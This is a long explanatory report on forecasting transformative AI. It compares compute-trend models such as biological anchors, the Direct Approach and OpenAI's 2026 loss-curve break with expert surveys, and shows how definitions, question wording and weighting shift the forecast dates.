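# Combining compute trends and expert surveys to forecast transformative AI, and how the weights change the result

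## What is being forecast, and from what evidence?

Forecasts of transformative AI (TAI) estimate when artificial intelligence will affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters have two main kinds of evidence. The first is measurements of how fast computing power grows, methods improve, and AI systems get better at tasks. The second is the judgement of AI researchers and of people with a good record at forecasting. The two often give dates decades apart, so anyone who wants a single forecast has to decide how to combine them and how much weight to give each.

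Two results from 2026 show how far apart forecasts can be. In the spring, the median expert on a large standing panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, if it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, worked mainly from data on recent AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

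The panel was forecasting AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work for an acceptable price. The AI Futures Project was forecasting AI that can take over the research inside an AI company, which could exist for some time before any AI can do the job of a good tax lawyer. Part of the 23-year gap therefore exists because the two groups were forecasting different things. This is probably the smaller part, but explaining why requires some definitions.

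### The milestones, from narrow to broad

The narrowest milestone here is the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as AI good enough that the leading AI company would give up its human programmers rather than its use of AI for coding, if it had to give up one. Human engineers might still be useful alongside an automated coder, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone.

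A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to do that and more. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the extra ingredient is "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A SAR matches the best human researcher on taste and can also automate all the coding, which leaves an AI company with no need of human researchers. Other forecasters draw the line a little differently. The target in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is the one in the title, and the model makes no distinction between engineering skill and taste. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

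None of this requires any competence at law, accounting or marketing. AGI does, though how much depends on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a demanding one: a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan around a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only across a "wide range" of non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI. Its nearest equivalent is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

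High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is harder still, because it includes physical work such as wiring a house. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

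The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and there the 50% date was 2116. The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. The wording may have affected the answers, or respondents may think the two are less closely connected than they look. The gap is three times as wide as the one between the panel and the AI Futures Project, even though both questions arguably describe the same event.

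TAI has no fixed place in this order because, unlike the others, it is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers have often defined it more concretely as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. AI well short of HLMI might cause this if it automated enough of science, or HLMI might exist for years before it had much visible effect on the economy.

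People disagree about how long the delay would be. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people build it into widely used products, and then it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a capable enough AI could help with its own rollout. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

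*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines TAI differently, as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Its 2018 survey of attendees at three AI conferences shows that the forecast depends heavily on the share chosen. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could collectively do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years. For 90% of tasks the figure was 25 years, and for 99% it was 50.

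Of the two targets forecast in 2026, TED-AI sets a higher bar for performance than the panel's AGI, since it requires matching the best experts, while the panel's AGI requires beating the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The harder target should have made the AI Futures Project's date later and closer to the panel's, but it hardly did.

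The comparison is still rough. The panel answered six months earlier and was asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The question also did not exclude a deliberate slowdown, and the cost conditions differ. But these differences seem unlikely to explain more than a modest part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, definitions explain some of the disagreement, but a good deal remains among people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data.

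### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

The oldest and best-measured data series is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Shah and colleagues collect the main estimates. From 2010 to 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year.

Developers also learn to do more with each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to hit a fixed level halved roughly every eight months. A better method therefore works as a multiplier on hardware, and forecasters put the two together as effective compute:

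effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year. If its largest run grows fourfold each year, that run will use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later. Over the same period, efficiency doubles three times, an eightfold gain. Effective compute is then 1.28 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what the lab would have needed to get the same result with its old methods. The total gain is 128-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). About 1.2 of those orders come from the bigger run and 0.9 from better methods.

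The efficiency estimate is less certain than the compute estimate. Operations can be counted, at least in principle, but efficiency has to be measured by comparing models from different years on a chosen task, and the result depends on the task. For image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, efficiency doubled every 16 months. Using that rate in the example lowers the two-year gain from 128-fold to about 45-fold. Both growth rates are also historical averages, and the pace has changed. METR recently estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier.

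Forecasting a date from effective compute requires a threshold, the amount at which the milestone arrives. Ajeya Cotra based the threshold in her 2020 report forecasting TAI on the human brain. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project instead extrapolated AI systems' benchmarked time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had come to favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, partly because it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need.

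Measurement and judgement are less distinct than the usual contrast suggests. Only some of the numbers in the AI Futures Model come from data, and its authors call the rest intuitive guesses. One of the trends they extrapolated in November 2026 is based on AI company staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which are effectively survey data. Conversely, researchers who answer a questionnaire have presumably seen the same graphs as everyone else. They are familiar with the technology but not necessarily good at forecasting, a limitation that Grace and colleagues point out about their own respondents.

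### Arrival curves, median dates and weights

A careful forecast is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, so it starts near zero and never falls. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution; we call it an arrival curve. The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

Headlines tend to report only the median of a forecast, which can hide most of a disagreement. In August 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project published curves showing the probability that the automated coder will have arrived by a given date. Daniel Kokotajlo's reached 10% in January 2027, 50% in November 2027 and 90% in April 2030. Eli Lifland's reached 10% in June 2027, 50% in January 2030 and 90% in October 2070. Their medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart because Lifland gave much more weight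 to the possibility that some part of the overall picture is wrong.

A probability curve also need not reach 100%. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year falls between 2050, when the conditional curve passes 50%, and 2065, when it passes 75%. This is approximate because it multiplies medians taken across different people. Comparing the conditional 2050 date with an unconditional forecast from a compute model makes the panel look several years more bullish than it was.

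A weight is a source's share of influence in a combined forecast, and the weights sum to one. Suppose a compute model gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2035 and a survey gives it 20%. With equal weights, the average is 45%, so the combined median falls after 2035. If the model instead gets a weight of 0.7 and the survey 0.3, the average is 55% and the median falls before 2035, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Both forecasts must also concern the same milestone, because the average of a SAR curve and an HLMI curve would not be the probability of any specific milestone.

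### Three ways of blending

Forecasters can combine measurement and judgement in at least three ways. They can ask experts to estimate a model's inputs, such as how much compute a milestone will require, and calculate the date from those estimates. They can take a weighted average of finished forecasts, such as one arrival curve from a compute model and one from a survey. Or they can run a model and adjust its result by judgement, as Lifland did in December 2025 when he moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

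Forecasters freely mix trends and expert opinion. For their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues each chose their own weights for three methods of estimating what an automated coder requires, and their model combined the three into one forecast. The model also already contained their guesses for other inputs. A date that appears to come from a trend can therefore depend on expert opinion at several points. Averaging that date with a survey gives opinion more influence on the result than the stated weights suggest.

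## How does growth in computing power become a date?

A compute-based forecast compares the effective compute needed to train TAI with the effective compute developers will be able to put into their largest training run in each future year. TAI becomes feasible when the available compute reaches the amount needed.

Three trends determine how much computing power is available. Developers spend more on their largest training run, each dollar buys more operations as chips improve, and better methods get more out of each operation. Spending times operations per dollar gives training compute. The amount required for transformative AI is much harder to estimate, so forecasters spread their probability over a range that can cover many orders of magnitude.

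### A worked example

Suppose TAI takes a million times more effective compute than today's largest training run, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the gap shrinks by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, since log₁₀ 4.5 ≈ 0.65. Efficiency gains of 3.5-fold a year shrink it by another 0.54. The total is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which closes the gap in about five years. If compute growth slows to twofold a year and efficiency gains stay the same, the total falls to 0.85 and closing the gap takes about seven years.

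| Growth per year | Years to close 3 orders | Years to close 6 orders | Years to close 9 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.5×, efficiency 3.5× | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Compute 2×, efficiency 3.5× | 3.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

A forecaster who gets the computing requirement wrong by three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand, is therefore off by only 2.5 years at the faster pace, when available computing power grows about sixteenfold a year. The slowdown itself adds about as many years. The same error shifts the date further when growth is slower, because each order of magnitude takes longer to cover.

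Growth in compute probably has to slow eventually, because somebody has to pay for it. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, spending on the largest run has to grow 3.2-fold a year for compute to grow 4.5-fold. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 billion to $340 billion in five years. On the slower path, the run that closes the gap after seven years costs about $13 billion. Anyone who thinks the requirement is far above today's compute is therefore also forecasting how long investors will keep paying.

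To get an arrival curve, a forecaster replaces the example's single requirement with a distribution. Suppose it is a bell curve centered on the same six orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three. At the faster pace, the probability that the largest run is big enough reaches 16% after 2.5 years, 50% after five and 84% after 7.5. About 2% of the bell curve lies below what today's largest run uses. Since TAI has not arrived, the forecaster has to remove that 2% and scale up the rest. This barely changes the median here, but it can matter a good deal when more of the probability lies at the low end of the range.

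### Anchoring the requirement on biology

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Evolution has produced general intelligence once, so Cotra estimated how much computation that took as a guide to how much machines might need. There are several ways to count this computation, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. If a brain performs something like 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor also counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, on the theory that natural selection did most of the training. That comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

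Three more anchors are based on the amount of data needed to train an artificial neural network about as large as the brain. That amount depends on the "effective horizon", roughly how long the network has to work before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Feedback comes almost at once when predicting the next word, but might take months or years when running a company. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons, and a horizon a thousand times longer makes the training run a thousand times larger. The last anchor bases the number of adjustable parameters on the human genome, which holds far less information than the brain, and uses a long horizon because feedback in evolution comes about once a generation.

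In a later review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave the anchors a range of 10²⁴ FLOP (the low end for a human lifetime) to 10⁵² FLOP (the high end for evolution). Developers passed the bottom of that range years ago without producing TAI. Crossing all 28 orders of magnitude would take only 23 years at 1.2 orders a year, if developers could sustain that rate.

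Cotra projected algorithmic efficiency, the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend. She assumed that spending on a single training run would eventually level off at around 1% of the largest economy's output. She then averaged her anchors, which are different estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, using weights she chose herself, and got a median date of 2052. According to Epoch AI, the same distribution gives a 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031 and 78% by 2100.

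Almost every step of this calculation requires judgement. Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Cotra also had to decide how efficiently machines would learn compared with brains, which horizon was relevant, how much weight to give each anchor and how much money companies would eventually spend. She had data on past computing prices but had to guess how they would change. Two years later she moved her median to 2040 with the same model. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative and become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. More recent models of this type tend to give even earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues put their central estimates in the 2030s.

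The main objection is that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much compute a machine needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that an artificial system can reach the same result by a completely different route. The compute it needs therefore depends on which algorithms people discover, which can't be learned by measuring neurons. On this view, multiplying the brain's figure by a careful efficiency projection only makes an irrelevant number look precise.

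Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the anchors are still useful as a rough upper limit. TAI arrives early if researchers find something cleverer than what evolution found, and otherwise brute force on the scale of the anchors might still work. The forecast estimates when that becomes affordable. This seems right, but it is a concession, because the 2052 median looks much more like a date by which TAI has probably become possible than a best guess at when it will arrive. Even that limit isn't guaranteed, since a very large training run might fail for lack of suitable data or tasks.

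### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to avoid relying on biology. Their Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to the size of its training run. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Some loss will always remain because human writing is never fully predictable, but the rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows. In the widely used law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, reducible loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, provided developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more data.

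Reducible loss also measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a human's. The judge reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the writer is human, each token gives the judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the reducible loss. If the loss is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens to go from even odds to 90% confidence, because the odds have to rise from 1:1 to 9:1 and ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the loss is 0.001, the judge needs about 2,200.

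Suppose the judge could read an entire scientific paper and still not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that good could presumably write the paper, and a model that can write good papers can do research. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore estimated how much compute it would take to reduce the reducible loss to that level, and used that amount as the requirement for TAI.

The data determine the scaling law within the tested range, but forecasters have to choose the length of text. With an exponent of −0.15, making the convincing passage ten times longer takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or more than five years of growth in the worked example. Barnett and Besiroglu also had to estimate how much worse real readers are than the ideal judge, because a model only has to convince real readers.

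They offered the result as an upper bound, for much the same reason that Karnofsky defended the anchors. An AI system might do excellent research in a style clearly unlike a human's. It might also learn by trial and error after learning to predict text, which the scaling law leaves out. This second omission has turned out to be large.

### How fast are compute and efficiency growing?

The usual figure for growth in frontier training compute is four- to fivefold a year, from a 2024 estimate by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán at Epoch AI. Estimates of efficiency vary far more.

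One way to estimate efficiency is to fit a scaling law to models from different years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets each parameter and each piece of training data become more effective over time. The rate of that improvement is the efficiency gain, and it gives the eight-month halving time for language models in the previous section, or a little under threefold a year.

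*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead works backwards from the growth of time horizons. It estimates how much of that growth the extra training compute could explain and attributes the rest to better methods. Its central estimate for the improvement from better methods is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. In the worked example, with compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, the gap of six orders of magnitude would close in 6.4 years at the low end of that interval and 2.7 years at the high end. This 3.7-year difference is larger than the change in the date caused by a thousandfold error in the compute requirement.

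*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer and somewhat lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, pooled from four published figures. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the compute needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance, so his figure can't directly replace an estimate of training efficiency. His most relevant source tracked the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding the part due to better hardware. He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to his model.

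Direct experiments give a slower rate, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains multiply to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Public recipes probably lag behind what the leading companies know, and 10¹⁹ FLOP is tiny by current standards.

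The small scale matters because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces it by a factor of four at 10²⁵. Patel and Han similarly suspect that model design contributed mainly by making very large runs possible. If so, some of the measured efficiency gain happened because compute was growing, and would not have continued without that growth. The worked example kept efficiency growth at 3.5-fold when compute growth slowed, which may have been too high.

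### What if compute growth slows?

Whitfill and colleagues studied exactly this case. They wanted to know what would happen to METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, if compute stopped growing at its old rate. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)

growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, λ describes how much faster progress gets when researchers can run more experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation is a long-run result, but at compute's recent growth rate, efficiency settles into this pattern within months.

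If training and experimental compute grow together, both terms depend on compute. Time horizons and compute have both grown steadily, which then implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. In the worked example, cutting yearly compute growth from 4.5-fold to twofold would also cut the yearly efficiency gain from 0.54 orders of magnitude to 0.25. The six-order gap would then take about 11 years to close, instead of the seven it would take if the efficiency gain stayed at 0.54.

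Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods are almost the same and the compute varies, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. They do not consider the test decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened a little at the top.

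The forecast combines a reconstruction of OpenAI's research spending since 2018 with the company's own projection to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On this path, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown starts. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer still. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven.

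The projected delay depends mainly on whether a shortage of experiments or of researchers limits progress. The main model includes only experiments. Adding human researchers hardly changes the result, because halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI could do the researchers' work, research labour might grow many times faster, a case Whitfill and colleagues say their model does not cover. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the projected slowdown would begin. If that date is right, the seven-year delay may never happen.

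Recent data also contradict the assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. According to METR's updated figures, cited by Tadepalli, time horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days since 2023. Unless compute accelerated by a similar amount, something else was driving part of the growth. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model that can already predict text practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies began to rely on it much more heavily at about that time.

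### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Forecasters rarely see these trends from inside a leading company, but in November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

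*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written at METR with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Equivalently, the typical probability a new model assigned to the correct next token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from four to ten.

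Steady growth in effective compute should have produced a loss curve that gradually flattened, because under a scaling law each further order of magnitude of compute reduces loss by less. A forecast that extended OpenAI's loss curve at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

This probably reflects an unusually slow earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A sevenfold acceleration in AI progress is hard to believe. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year before the break, and the usual scaling law applied, a fall in loss seven times as fast would require effective compute to grow more than a hundred-million-fold a year afterwards, which nobody can achieve.

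In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) makes the same case from OpenAI's history. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, on much more hardware than its previous base models had used. That would produce a steep drop even if the underlying trends in compute and methods had not changed, and the steep part should end once OpenAI has caught up.

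Measurement problems may also explain some of the break. OpenAI's test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, which GPT-4o introduced in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later slope look steeper. The change could not have caused the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and so far there seems to be little reason to think it is.

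Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, provides a partial check. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it was already falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the catching-up story, although there could also be some general acceleration. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

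Loss and capability have also diverged, which makes forecasting harder. Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. Epoch's index had accelerated in 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's models was barely changing. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, and METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimates that, among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best scores did overall (95% interval 35–75%).

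This counts against using pretraining loss alone to set the requirement, as the Direct Approach does. By that measure, OpenAI hardly got closer to TAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its systems became far more capable. Effective compute can include the gains from later training, but then someone has to decide how much pretraining each gain is worth, which makes the estimate less of a straightforward measurement.

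Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the x-axis instead of dates, and forecasters could use that version too. If the 2026 models improved mainly because the training runs were larger, the new pace will last only as long as the spending does, whereas better methods might keep the loss falling for a while even on a fixed budget.

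## How are experts asked about AI timelines, and what do they answer?

A survey can forecast TAI without estimating how much compute it requires. Researchers describe a milestone, ask experts when they expect it, and combine the answers into one forecast. The experts may base their answers on compute trends, their own research, or recent reading, and usually nobody can tell which.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys, with other definitions and respondents, have mostly put the 50% date between the 2040s and about 2060, and the main exception comes from changing a few words in the question.

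### From three answers to an arrival curve

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach each one. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and estimated the probability of HLMI by each date. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

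Tom Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people who filled in years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose one person gave these answers. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and level off towards 100%, with one setting for shape and one for scale. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years, the curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, close to the person's answers. It also gives probabilities for the years in between, such as 24% after 10 years and 68% after 30.

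A curve with two parameters can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. He refitted the answers with more flexible curves that match all three points exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, so using the simpler curves seems fairly harmless.

Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging all the respondents' probabilities for each year, so a person who answered "never" counts as roughly 0% in every year. Averaging the dates would not have worked, because the analysis treats "never" as 100 million years, which would put the average date for a 90% chance of HLMI more than 450,000 years away.

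This method still gives a confident minority a lot of influence. The median answer for the probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 2%, but the mean was 12%. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead, although he has very little confidence that this is better. For every milestone he checked, the median curve was below the mean curve in the early years and above it later. Someone mainly worried about AI arriving soon would therefore see a smaller risk in the median curve.

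### What AI researchers answered

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked for the email address of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered $50, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about the future of AI. This seems to have worked reasonably well, since most groups of researchers responded at similar rates and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. But that low percentage also means that few of the answers came from people who had studied the question closely.

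Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents about HLMI and another about full automation of labour. The 2047 date for HLMI comes from 1,714 usable answers from the first group, who also gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The 2116 date for full automation comes from 774 people in the second group, who gave it a 10% chance by 2037.

Grace had led two earlier rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first, in which 352 researchers (21% of those contacted) answered in 2016. The second, in 2022, had 738 respondents. These are the 50% dates from all three, as the 2023 survey's authors now calculate them:

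| Year of survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the second period. Grace and colleagues also added four new venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest, so the larger set of venues probably doesn't explain the shift.

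Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This is consistent with the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, which depends on the hardest task rather than the typical one. Still, if respondents had derived the HLMI date from their forecasts for individual tasks, those forecasts would probably have changed more. They may have been reacting to a general impression that AI was moving fast.

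Comparing rounds is also risky because each one has different respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% date of 2060, hardly different from the 2016 result. But among people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. Where respondents come from matters too. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

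For a rough extrapolation, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 years for full automation. This is only a weak reason to trust the HLMI date more, because the calculation ignores any acceleration, which would make the true date earlier, and concerns one area at a time, whereas HLMI requires AI to reach human level in all of them.

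Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. (AI Impacts is the research group behind the surveys.) As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog had no post reporting them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. A combined forecast that uses the 2023 survey today relies on opinions from October of that year, before the faster growth in time horizons and benchmark scores described in the previous section had become obvious.

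### How the wording moves the date

People who filled in years expected HLMI much sooner than people who filled in probabilities. When Grace and colleagues calculated the two groups' forecasts separately, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. In the raw answers, the median person who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median person who filled in probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference.

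Nobody knows which version of the question gets more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight to get the 2047 date. Using only the answers from people who filled in years would have given 2040, and using only the other group's answers would have given 2057. The 2022 survey had the same problem, but the difference between the versions doesn't explain the shift between the rounds, since even the later 2023 date is earlier than the combined 2022 date.

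Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much bigger effect. The two questions also have other differences, and Grace and colleagues suggest several ways these could affect the answers. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific difficult jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought the question was about when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of AGI forecasts, which describes the full automation date as one that requires economic deployment.

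Adamczewski argues that the two questions are close enough to count as two versions of one question. He points out that Grace and colleagues combined the answers given in years with those given in probabilities, so keeping the answers about tasks and occupations separate is a little inconsistent. Separating them also lets people pick the date they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both that date and the date for full automation.

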